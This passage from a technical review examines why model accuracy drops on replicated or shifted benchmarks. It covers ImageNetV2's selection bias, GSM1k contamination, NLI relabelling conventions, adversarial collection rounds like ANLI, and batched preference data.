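| Which photos the researchers kept | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
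|---|---|---|
| a mix matching the selection frequencies of the original photos | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| photos with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| the ten most frequently selected photos in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

When the new workers judged the original photos, the average selection frequency was 0.71. All three test sets contain correctly labelled photos from the same website, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them. The researchers conjectured that small variations in human annotation had caused the drop on ImageNetV2, the version with matched frequencies. Models also lost 3 to 15 points on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. For that test set, two of the researchers did the work of the original student labelers.

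*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNetV2 accuracy drop to a statistical error that would have occurred even if the new workers had judged exactly like the old ones. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that new annotators matter than it first appears.

The error comes from matching photos on a noisy measurement. About ten workers judged each photo, so its measured selection frequency was often too high or too low. Suppose that 90% of workers would select a clear photo of a goldfish and 50% would select an unclear one. If ten workers look at a photo and eight of them select it, the probability that it is clear is

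p(clear | 8 of 10) = 0.194c / (0.194c + 0.044(1 − c))

where c is the share of clear photos in the collection it came from, and 0.194 and 0.044 are the probabilities of getting exactly eight votes for a clear and an unclear photo. ImageNet had already gone through one round of filtering, so suppose c is 0.8 there and 0.2 in the unfiltered Flickr pool. A photo with eight votes is then clear with 95% probability if it comes from ImageNet, but with only 52% probability if it comes from Flickr. The researchers would count the two as a match, although the Flickr photo is much more likely to be an unclear one that got lucky.

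Engstrom and colleagues checked this by having 40 workers judge each photo, with old and new photos mixed together in the same grids. In the original measurement, the new photos had a selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the old ones. In the new measurement, the new photos had the lower frequency, at 80.7% compared with 85.2%. When the researchers repeated the matching on the earlier data with five workers per photo instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

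They then estimated how accurate models would be on the new photos if these really had the same mix of selection frequencies as the old ones. Using the 40-worker measurements directly, the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and a standard bias correction reduced the drop to 4.6. Their final estimate, from a statistical model of the noise, was 3.6 points, with an error of ±1.5. The exact figure depends on the modelling choices, but by all three methods, the matching accounts for at least half of the drop.

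The models did lose accuracy on the photos in ImageNetV2, but the reanalysis changes the explanation for the loss. The new photos were less clear on average because of how the researchers selected them, and this had very little to do with who the workers were.

A change of workers could still account for some of the remaining 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues describe how this could happen if the two groups apply somewhat different standards. Suppose the original workers accepted only photos in which the goldfish was prominent, while the later workers accepted any photo that showed the whole fish. Models will probably do better on the old photos, which have passed both tests, than on the new ones, which have passed only the second, even though both standards are reasonable. The researchers thought this effect was hard to measure without knowing more about how each group worked. They also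 left out differences between individual workers, some of whom select more photos than others regardless of class, and expected that including these differences would explain more of the drop.

The reanalysis also weakens the original study's argument against an adaptivity gap, which was that newer models improved more on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. In the original study, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.1 extra points on ImageNetV2. After the correction, the figure is 1.01 ± 0.09. This still shows no sign of diminishing returns, but the gains on ImageNetV2 are no longer clearly larger than those on ImageNet.

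### Photos with more than one right answer

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, proposed another explanation for the drop. Many photos show several objects, but the test accepts only one label. A model that answers "desk" for a photo of a laptop on a desk gets no credit if the official label is "laptop". When they re-scored 315 models with a method that takes every valid label into account, the difference in scores between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 shrank substantially.

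They cite an earlier estimate that 30.0% of ImageNet photos and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 photos have several valid labels. This difference of 4.4 percentage points could explain a drop of at most 4.4 points, even if models got every such photo wrong and every other photo right. The estimate comes from 1,000 photos per dataset, so the sampling error of the difference is about ±4 points. Photos with several labels could be the main cause of the drop only if they were also harder in ImageNetV2 than in ImageNet. This explanation may partly overlap with that of Engstrom and colleagues, since workers may disagree more about a photo with several objects in it.

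People seem to label the new photos about as accurately as the original ones, according to an experiment cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). On the new Wikipedia questions for SQuAD, by contrast, people's scores fell at least as much as those of most models. Apparently, a careful person can identify a less clear photo that a model gets wrong and that many crowdworkers, going quickly through a grid of 48, don't select.

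ImageNetV2 and SQuAD therefore don't really conflict about new workers. The SQuAD team kept almost every question its workers wrote, apart from malformed ones, so no noisy filter made the new test set harder. Researchers who repeat a collection need to check its difficulty before they can attribute a lower score to the new workers.

### New maths problems for language models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to GSM8k, a benchmark for large language models. OpenAI published this set of about 8,500 school maths problems in 2021. Its test questions are on the internet, so a model may have seen them during training. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had people write a new set, GSM1k, and initially kept it private.

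Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the annotator's answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed that test and 1,375 passed a further quality check. The researchers then removed problems until the sizes of the answers resembled those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

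The GSM1k researchers checked the new set's difficulty more thoroughly than most replications do. Fourteen people who hadn't written any of the problems solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier. In another test, annotators saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, which is within sampling error of the 20% expected from guessing.

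The second test shows that the new writers' style isn't obvious to a reader, but a word-count classifier might still detect it. The researchers also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. But these models solve very few such problems, so their scores had little room to differ.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models lost accuracy, whatever its size. The strongest models of mid-2024 lost little or nothing, and several Claude models did better on the new problems.

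The losses are concentrated in certain families of models, which suggests that those models' GSM8k scores were inflated. If the new writers had made the problems harder or stranger, one would expect models in every family to lose accuracy, as happened with SQuAD's questions about Amazon reviews. Most of the loss belongs to the adaptivity gap rather than the distribution gap. Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

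Memorised test questions explain only part of the drop in accuracy on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k's test questions, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probability also tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the GSM8k text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data includes a few GSM8k problems, had very small drops.

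The researchers suggest that some developers may have trained on data resembling GSM8k, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it. Training on imitations of GSM8k could also teach a model the habits of GSM8k's writers. If so, the change of writers would explain some of the drop in accuracy, but only in models that had learned those habits. Results on GSM1k can't distinguish this effect from ordinary memorisation.

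Another way to detect memorisation is to turn existing problems into templates and fill in new numbers. Zhang and colleagues point out that templates cover only a small part of the range of possible problems. Templates also keep the original writers' wording, so they can't show whether a model depends on it. GSM1k is more useful for testing the effect of new writers, but it has the same limitation as SQuAD. The answer to a maths problem is a number, which a model can't guess from a writer's favourite words the way it can guess one of three labels.

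### New labels for old pairs

If new workers label the old items, p(x) stays the same, and any systematic change in the labels is a labelling shift. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had new workers relabel the original ImageNet test photos using a more careful procedure. The improvements of recent models were substantially smaller when measured against the new labels than against the original ones. The researchers suspected that models had begun to fit the peculiarities of the original labelling procedure, much as a model can learn a writer's habits.

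For NLI, the largest relabelling described here is ChaosNLI (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), which contains examples from SNLI and MultiNLI, each labelled by 100 crowdworkers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had studied disagreement over NLI labels a year earlier in *Inherent disagreements in human textual inferences*. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) summarise the two studies as showing that people inherently disagree about some NLI labels, in ways that depend on the example.

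If disagreement is inherent, a new majority label doesn't necessarily mean that the new workers think differently. Suppose 55% of the whole population of workers would call a pair neutral and 45% would call it a contradiction. Five workers chosen at random will produce a majority for "contradiction" 41% of the time. With 100 workers, this happens about 13% of the time. A pair can therefore be labeled a contradiction in SNLI and neutral in ChaosNLI, where more workers give a better estimate of p(y | x), even if both groups came from the same population and p(y | x) never changed.

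Chance alone would change labels in no consistent direction, except that some earlier errors would be corrected. A labelling shift should produce a consistent tendency, such as more neutral labels for a recognisable kind of pair. Chen and colleagues found that when the majority label in ChaosNLI differed from the original, the change was usually between neutral and one of the other two labels. They attribute part of this to a difference in the instructions.

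### One pair, two conventions

That difference concerns reference determinacy, the assumption that the premise and the hypothesis describe the same situation. The label for the sinking boats pair also depended on this assumption. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a real pair from SNLI. The premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five of SNLI's annotators called this a contradiction, because a road with a crowd beside it isn't lonely. But if the two sentences may describe different roads, both can be true, and the label should be neutral.

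Neither label is a mistake, because SNLI's instructions called for a shared situation, while ChaosNLI's workers had no explicit instruction on this point and had to decide for themselves. The pair's wording is the same under both conventions, so no analysis of the writers' style could detect the change.

Since no model can match both labels of such a pair, a labelling shift puts a limit on its scores. If the old and new labels differ on a share d of the examples, the model's accuracies must satisfy

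accuracy(old) + accuracy(new) ≤ 2 − d

If the old and new labelling conventions differ on 10% of the pairs, a model that is perfect under the old one will score exactly 90% under the new one. The ten-point drop comes from the change in convention, though it may look like a failure to generalise. Better data from the original workers wouldn't help, because the model has already learned their convention perfectly.

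To estimate how common such pairs are, Chen and colleagues examined 500 SNLI pairs and 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They judged the reference ambiguous in about 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MultiNLI pairs. ChaosNLI's workers were more likely to choose neutral for these pairs than for the rest, as one would expect if some workers didn't assume a shared situation. These percentages may not hold for the full SNLI and MultiNLI corpora, and an ambiguous reference might change a pair's label but doesn't have to.

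The study's evidence about disagreement is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues correlated the number of votes for one label with the number for another, and treated a strongly negative correlation as a sign that workers distinguish the two labels clearly. They write that workers distinguish contradiction from neutral better when the reference is clear, but their table shows the opposite. For SNLI, the correlation is −0.23 for pairs with a clear reference and −0.61 for ambiguous ones, and the MultiNLI correlations differ in the same direction. The table and text would agree if the two rows had been swapped by mistake.

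Another weakness of the measure is that the three vote counts for each pair always add up to 100, so a correlation between two of them also depends on how often workers choose the third label. Ambiguous pairs get more neutral votes, which can change the correlations even when the level of agreement stays the same.

Chen and colleagues also tested how a model trained under SNLI's convention performs on text for which the convention makes no sense. Their benchmark, RefNLI, pairs factual claims with Wikipedia sentences retrieved by a search engine, mostly from pages about something else. The researchers labelled 1,143 pairs themselves: 905 were neutral, 66 were contradictions, 37 were entailments and 135 were too ambiguous to label. In one neutral pair, the claim is about coal deposits in Wales and the sentence is about rare-earth deposits in an unnamed place.

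They trained the language model T5-large on different NLI datasets and tested it on these pairs. It recognised only 22% of the neutral pairs as neutral when trained on SNLI alone, 42% when trained on MultiNLI, 67% when trained on Adversarial NLI, and 54% when trained on five datasets together. The five-dataset version labelled about 390 pairs as contradictions, of which only 61 were. If such a model were used to check facts, it would often label a claim false because the claim was paired with an unrelated sentence.

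These error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample. The researchers had first run another NLI model, RoBERTa, over the retrieved sentences and kept only the pairs it labelled as entailment or contradiction. Since most of these pairs are actually neutral, RefNLI consists largely of RoBERTa's mistakes, and a T5 model trained on similar data is likely to repeat them. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model given only eight examples, correctly labelled 90% of the neutral pairs, but the pairs hadn't been selected using its mistakes.

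Besides changing the convention, RefNLI takes its sentences from Wikipedia rather than photo captions, and uses a search engine rather than a person to pair them. The SNLI model's low score is therefore partly due to covariate shift, but the benchmark can't be used to measure how much.

Another experiment gives some evidence that the labelling convention matters. Chen and colleagues removed training pairs that were labelled entailment or contradiction but had few words in common, on the theory that such labels often depend on assuming a shared situation. They measured overlap as the number of different words found in both sentences divided by the number found in either, and removed such pairs if they scored below 0.15. The race car pair scores about 0.06, because its sentences share only the word "a". After this filtering, the model trained on all five datasets recognised 69% of RefNLI's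 neutral pairs, up from 54%. Only 20% of the contradictions it predicted were correct, up from 16%, so most of the false alarms remained.

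## Rounds of collection against a changing model

When researchers repeat a collection, they try to change only the writers. In an adversarial dataset such as ANLI, which was collected in three rounds, the writers also have a new model to fool in each round.

### One round, step by step

Nie and colleagues gave each Mechanical Turk worker a target label and a passage to use as the premise. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit the label and then saw the probability the model assigned to each of the three labels. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again until the model made a mistake or the worker ran out of tries.

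If the model was wrong, the worker explained why, and two other workers checked the label, with a third breaking any tie. One round 2 passage contrasts melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The writer's contradiction was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the model labelled an entailment. One checker thought the pair was neutral, but the other two agreed with the writer, so the researchers kept it as a verified error.

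After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and used it as the next opponent.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing model | BERT-Large | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | the same, plus round 2 |
| Source texts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, formal speech, how-to guides, RTE |
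| Permitted tries | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Pay | initial rate | higher | higher again |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |

The paper gives no amounts for the pay, but in every round writers also earned a bonus for each verified error.

The verified error rate fell by more than half after round 1, which Nie and colleagues took as a sign that the models were improving. It rose slightly in round 3, but on that round's Wikipedia passages alone it fell further, to 6.92%. The comparison is rough because the higher limit on tries let writers make more failed attempts on the most difficult passages, which also lowers the error rate.

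Checkers confirmed 62% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 but only about half in the later rounds. As the models improved, a larger share of the apparent errors came from doubtful labels.

ANLI's development and test sets contain only verified model errors, while its training set also includes the hypotheses that the model labelled correctly. The paper's counts imply that only about 6% of the training examples are verified errors. The training and test sets therefore have different distributions even within a round.

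### What carries over to the next round

The BERT results show how much training on one round helps with the others. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| plus round 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| plus round 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

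After training on more than 62,000 examples from the first two rounds, BERT still scored at chance on round 3. Adding round 3's training data raised its score by 12.7 points. The first two rounds have more in common, since both use Wikipedia passages collected in the same way, and adding round 2's data raised the round 1 score by 13.1 points.

Part of the pattern follows from the design, so it doesn't by itself show that each round is a nearly separate distribution. The round 3 opponents had already trained on rounds 1 and 2. If they had learned to handle some type of hypothesis, few hypotheses of that type could enter the round 3 test set, because it contains only their mistakes. The test set therefore leaves out much of what a model could learn from the earlier rounds. BERT wasn't the opponent in round 3, but it probably learned many of the same things from the same data.

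The jump from 0% to 44.2% on round 1 is also misleading, because annotators wrote that round's examples to fool BERT. RoBERTa, trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 47.6% on the same examples.

### Hypothesis-only models on ANLI

Nie and colleagues also trained a hypothesis-only RoBERTa on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all of ANLI, and compared it with a full model trained on the same data. The MultiNLI figures are for the matched development set.

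| Test data | Full model | Hypothesis-only model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 73.8% | 49.7% | 24.1 |
| ANLI round 2 | 48.9% | 46.3% | 2.6 |
| ANLI round 3 | 44.4% | 42.8% | 1.6 |
| SNLI | 92.6% | 71.4% | 21.2 |
| MultiNLI | 91.0% | 60.2% | 30.8 |

In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored barely higher with the premise than without it. The test sets have 1,000 and 1,200 examples, so differences this small could be due to chance. A RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, which suggests that poor training data was not the cause. Nie and colleagues therefore concluded that the test examples are very hard.

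Annotators were trying to fool RoBERTa in both of those rounds, which lowers its score with the full input. But that can't be the whole explanation, because BERT, trained on the same data, scored 48.3% and 43.5%, also hardly better than the hypothesis-only RoBERTa. XLNet did somewhat better, at 50.7% and 48.3%.

The hypothesis-only scores of 42.8% to 49.7% are well above chance, so ANLI also has artifacts. They differ from those of the older datasets, at least in the test set. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. A model trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 47.0% on SNLI and 51.9% on matched MultiNLI.

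The way the researchers divided the data probably explains this asymmetry. The opposing models had all trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, so they would have learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction. A model was therefore likely to label a contradiction containing "nobody" correctly, which put the example in the training set. It was more likely to mislabel an entailment containing the word, and that example could go into the test set. The cue can therefore remain useful in ANLI's training data but be useless in its test data, even when the same person wrote examples for both.

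### Different kinds of inference

The content of the examples changed too. Nie and colleagues had an expert annotate 500 development examples from each round for the kinds of inference they required. The share involving numbers fell from 38% in round 1 to 32% in round 2. For round 3, the share is 10% in the paper's table but 17% in its text.

The table's average of 27% fits the 10% figure for round 3, but a later count supports 17%. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had one expert annotate all 3,200 development examples, using a more detailed version of the same scheme. Numerical reasoning contributed to the label in 40.8%, 38.5% and 20.3% of examples in the three rounds. The figures for rounds 1 and 2 are 3 to 6 points above the earlier ones, and 20.3% is above 17% by a similar amount. Sampling error is unlikely to explain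 the gap between 20.3% and 10%. By every count, numerical reasoning became much less common in round 3.

They suggest that changing the model could cause such a decline. If the first model is bad with numbers, writers will use numbers to fool it. The next model trains on those examples and improves, so the same trick works less often and fewer numerical examples reach the next development set.

The decline in numerical reasoning seems more likely to come from the new texts than from the new model. Numerical reasoning hardly changed between rounds 1 and 2, when the model changed but the type of text didn't. It halved in round 3, when most of the texts came from new genres. Nie and colleagues report that 73% of round 2 premises contain numbers, compared with 42% in round 3, and note that most Wikipedia articles have dates in their first line.

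The share of inferences labeled "basic" in the 2020 analysis, such as negation, comparisons and idioms, rose from 31.4% in round 1 to 41.2% in round 2. Both rounds used Wikipedia, so the change of model is a better explanation for the rise than a change in source text.

One of the numerical examples also shows how a correct label can become wrong over time. A passage describes a 2004 film called *Toolbox Murders* and the 1978 film that it remade. The hypothesis says that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the writer labeled it entailment. This was correct in 2019, when the writer calculated the ages, but a careful annotator would now choose a different label for the same text.

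### A test made of one model's mistakes

Keeping only one model's errors changes the distribution even if the writers do nothing differently. If p(x) describes all the hypotheses that people write, the distribution of those that fool the opponent is

p(x | opponent wrong) = p(x) · P(opponent wrong | x) / P(opponent wrong)

Round 2 had a verified error rate of 8.07%, so a type of example that always fools the model is about 12 times as common among the verified errors as among all the examples writers submitted, and a type that never fools the model is absent from the verified errors.

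Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to using such test sets as benchmarks. Filtering can remove examples that test skills the task requires but the opponent already has. It also rewards models for being different from the opponent, whether or not they are better. Two models might each get 100 of 1,000 ordinary examples wrong and share 40 of those errors. On a test made of the first model's 100 errors, the first scores 0% and the second 60%. A test made of the second model's errors reverses the ranking, though both models are 90% accurate on the original examples.

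ANLI's scores fit this objection. With the same training data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16.4 points in round 1, where annotators tried to fool BERT, but by only 0.6 and 0.9 points in rounds 2 and 3, where they tried to fool RoBERTa. Its lead on MultiNLI was 5 points.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a wider range of models on ANLI after training them on SNLI and MultiNLI. About half of the models scored at chance in round 1. Most did in rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. The researchers drew no strong conclusion because ANLI had only two kinds of opposing model.

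Their larger experiment shows that selection can sharply lower models' scores without any new writing. They applied AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples, to the existing MultiNLI validation set. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the text, then discards the examples that the classifiers usually get right. Most of the 18 models tested scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the researchers filtered it with DeBERTa, a strong model, none scored above 45%. The writers, instructions and source texts were the same before and after. Filtering with stronger models left more examples on which annotators disagreed, so some of the remaining examples may have been ambiguous or mislabelled.

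Models nearly always ranked lower when the filter used the same pretrained model. A low score on a filtered test can therefore reflect similarity to the filtering model as well as lack of skill.

The main reply is that adversarial tests are also hard for models other than the opponent. Nie and colleagues used several RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3, choosing one at random for each turn so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The models still scored well below chance, which suggested to the researchers that the whole class of model shares the weaknesses. The difficulty was therefore not specific to a single model, but it could still be specific to RoBERTa, the family all the opponents came from. The researchers pointed out that a future round could use a more varied set of models. Phang and colleagues also found that ANLI was harder for all the models, and that stronger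 models still tended to do better.

Checking the labels also selects examples. Writers looking for disagreement with a model may produce too many ambiguous examples, and requiring checkers to agree may then remove too many of them. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, trained one RoBERTa-Large on ANLI and another on SNLI and MultiNLI. They tested both on ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per example. The two models had similar accuracy, but the one trained on ANLI was much more overconfident, especially on ambiguous examples. Training on all three datasets removed the difference.

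Removing ambiguous examples from ANLI could have caused the overconfidence. Li and Michael acknowledge that a general change of domain could also have caused it, but they would then have expected a clear difference in accuracy too. Nie's results on the full test sets show such a difference. Training on ANLI alone gave an accuracy 9 points lower on SNLI and about 4.5 points lower on MultiNLI than training on those two datasets. A change of domain is therefore a more plausible explanation than the ChaosNLI results suggest.

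### Assigning writers at random

ANLI has no comparison group of people who wrote about the same passages without a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment with such a group. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model. In all, 741 people wrote questions, and each group worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

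The researchers then made three datasets of equal size for the BERT comparison. The first contains only questions that fooled BERT, the second contains randomly selected questions by people trying to fool it, and the third contains randomly selected ordinary questions. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores, the percentage of its answers that are identical to the reference answer.

| RoBERTa's training data | Ordinary questions | Random adversarial questions | Questions that fooled BERT |
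|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary questions | 74.4 | 67.0 | 42.9 |
| random adversarial questions | 72.5 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| questions that fooled BERT | 67.9 | 64.9 | 49.2 |

Because assignment was random, the top row separates two effects that ANLI combines. Asking people to fool a model lowered RoBERTa's score by 7.4 points. Keeping only the examples that fooled the model lowered it by another 24.1, although that model wasn't RoBERTa. Selection therefore lowered the score about three times as much as the change in how people wrote.

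Training on questions that fooled BERT recovered only 6.3 of the 31.5 points lost. Most of the loss therefore comes from questions that remain hard even after a model has trained on similar ones, rather than from unfamiliarity with the writers' habits.

Both effects are visible in the questions. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and that the writers noticed this.

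The study also found a much larger shift that involved no adversary. Its passages came from Natural Questions, a dataset built from real search queries. A RoBERTa model trained on 23,100 of those queries and their passages scored 73.5 on held-out queries, but only 32.7 on the crowdworkers' ordinary questions. The workers wrote about passages that the model had already trained on, so unfamiliar text can't explain the drop. Someone who has just read a passage evidently asks different questions from someone typing into a search engine. Some of the drop may also come from different conventions about answer length, since the gap was smaller with F1 (80.5 against 50.1), which gives partial credit.

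Training on adversarial questions helped models on other adversarial tests. On questions that another team had collected to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on the BERT-fooling questions scored 21.9, compared with 12.8 for one trained on ordinary questions. On other kinds of tests, adversarial training data usually hurt performance. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 question-answering datasets from other sources when it was trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones. DROP, whose creators had also used an adversarial procedure, was an exception for several models.

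Models trained on randomly chosen adversarial questions typically did better on these outside tests than models trained only on the successful ones, so the harm comes partly from training on a narrow selection. Adding the original training data made the adversarial data more competitive but gave it no clear advantage.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik's team collected only one round of data against each model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, thought many rounds might work better, because each updated model would lead writers to try something new. They ran 20 rounds of NLI collection on ten paragraphs, using only the labels entailment and contradiction.

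Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round. One group wrote without a model, one wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and one wrote against a RoBERTa model that the researchers updated after every round. All three groups worked at the same time of day, so that can't explain a difference between them.

This design can show whether the writing drifts between rounds even when the task stays the same. The grammatical complexity of the hypotheses stayed roughly constant over the 20 rounds when there was no model or a fixed one, and rose only when the model kept changing. On this measure, a new round changed the writing only if the task also changed. The rounds were only about a day apart and drew on the same pool of workers, so a longer gap might have a larger effect.

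The researchers compared the training data on 979 test examples that experts wrote without a model. People scored 93.2% on these examples. Ordinary data was best for the first four rounds, but data collected against the updated model was best by the end. RoBERTa trained on that data reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than when trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary data. The difference between the two kinds of data was statistically significant, but the significance test treated the examples as independent even though only eight people had written them.

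The two adversarial datasets also had weaker artifacts, though how much weaker depends on the measure. The calculations below adjust for the share of each label.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of the more common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Gain over always guessing that label, in points | 16.9 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
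| Entailments among hypotheses with high word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Entailments among all hypotheses | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Excess, in points | 12.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

The raw hypothesis-only score is 5.7 points lower with the updated model than with no model, but most of that difference comes from a more even balance of labels, and only 1.8 points remain after adjusting for it. But the link between word overlap and entailment nearly disappeared.

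Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT on each dataset to see whether the data suited only RoBERTa. ALBERT scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The updated-model data thus gave it a 2.7-point advantage over the ordinary data, about half of RoBERTa's gain. Some of the benefit therefore seems specific to RoBERTa's model family, but a good part of it transfers to ALBERT.

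The benefit didn't extend to other texts. On MultiNLI's mismatched test set and on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, all three RoBERTa models did about as well as one that hadn't trained on any of the new data. The study is therefore consistent with the randomised experiment, in which adversarial data usually hurt performance on outside datasets. It shows that 20 rounds can cover ten paragraphs more thoroughly than ordinary writing does, at about twice the cost per example.

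### Preference data in batches

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences now collect those preferences in similar rounds, though nobody is trying to fool the model. After each batch of comparisons, the company trains a new chatbot, which writes the responses for the next batch. The responses therefore change between batches, as do the people judging them.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example, in which Meta collected more than a million comparisons between pairs of chatbot responses in 14 weekly batches. Meta added annotators over time and deliberately collected longer conversations, while existing annotators grew more familiar with the work. As the chatbot improved, annotators more often rated the two responses about equally good, because both were of high quality.

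Near-ties limit how accurate any reward model can be. If 90% of annotators prefer one response, a perfect reward model will match a randomly chosen annotator's choice 90% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, the limit is 55%. Accuracy can therefore fall on later batches that contain more near-ties, even if annotators' tastes haven't changed and the reward model has learned them perfectly.

Later projects changed the texts even faster. For preference data involving images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes weekly updates to the set of models that supplied the responses. Annotators could also correct the response they preferred, which let them write text as well as judge it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) presents repeated collection as an advantage. Its test set has 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and a fresh collection would include newer chatbots, reflect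 any changes in people's preferences and reduce the risk that models had trained on the test data. But any of these differences could explain a change in a reward model's score between the old set and the new one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chat models over successive versions of a product, provides the most direct recent measurement. Reward models predicted the choices in later batches with about 55–60% accuracy for "static" chats and 50–55% for "interactive" ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on a batch consistently improved once the reward model had trained on it, while accuracy on earlier batches stayed the same or rose slightly. *CharacterFlywheel* suggests that each batch contains relatively distinct preferences.

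If the test comparisons weren't also in the training data, the improvement is evidence that near-ties aren't the only cause of the low scores, because a perfect model of people's preferences would have nothing to learn from a new batch of ties. The new patterns could be in the chatbots' responses or in the annotators' judgments. InstructGPT's reward models lost only 2.8 points on held-out labelers, which makes the responses the more likely cause, though the tasks are different. A company could check by having its current annotators judge old pairs of responses. If they made the same choices as the earlier annotators, the shift between batches would have to come from the responses.

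## Benchmarks that use another dataset as the shifted test

In many robustness studies, researchers train a model on one existing dataset, test it on another, and report the drop in accuracy as a failure to generalise out of distribution (OOD). This is much cheaper than repeating the data collection, but researchers need a rule for deciding which datasets count as OOD, and the published rules differ.

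### Three ways to choose a test set

Liu and colleagues, who built WANLI, tested models on eight other NLI datasets, including expert-written sentences and converted question-answering data. They called all eight OOD because the datasets' creators had worked independently of MultiNLI and WANLI. This criterion can be applied from the history of each dataset, without any measurements. But ANLI, one of the eight, is a doubtful case because its writers were trying to fool models trained on MultiNLI, so MultiNLI influenced which examples entered the test set.

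*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds 15 out-of-distribution test sets to GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. These test sets come from other domains but use the same labels as the training data. For models trained on MultiNLI, the test sets are SNLI, SICK and MultiNLI's own mismatched set.

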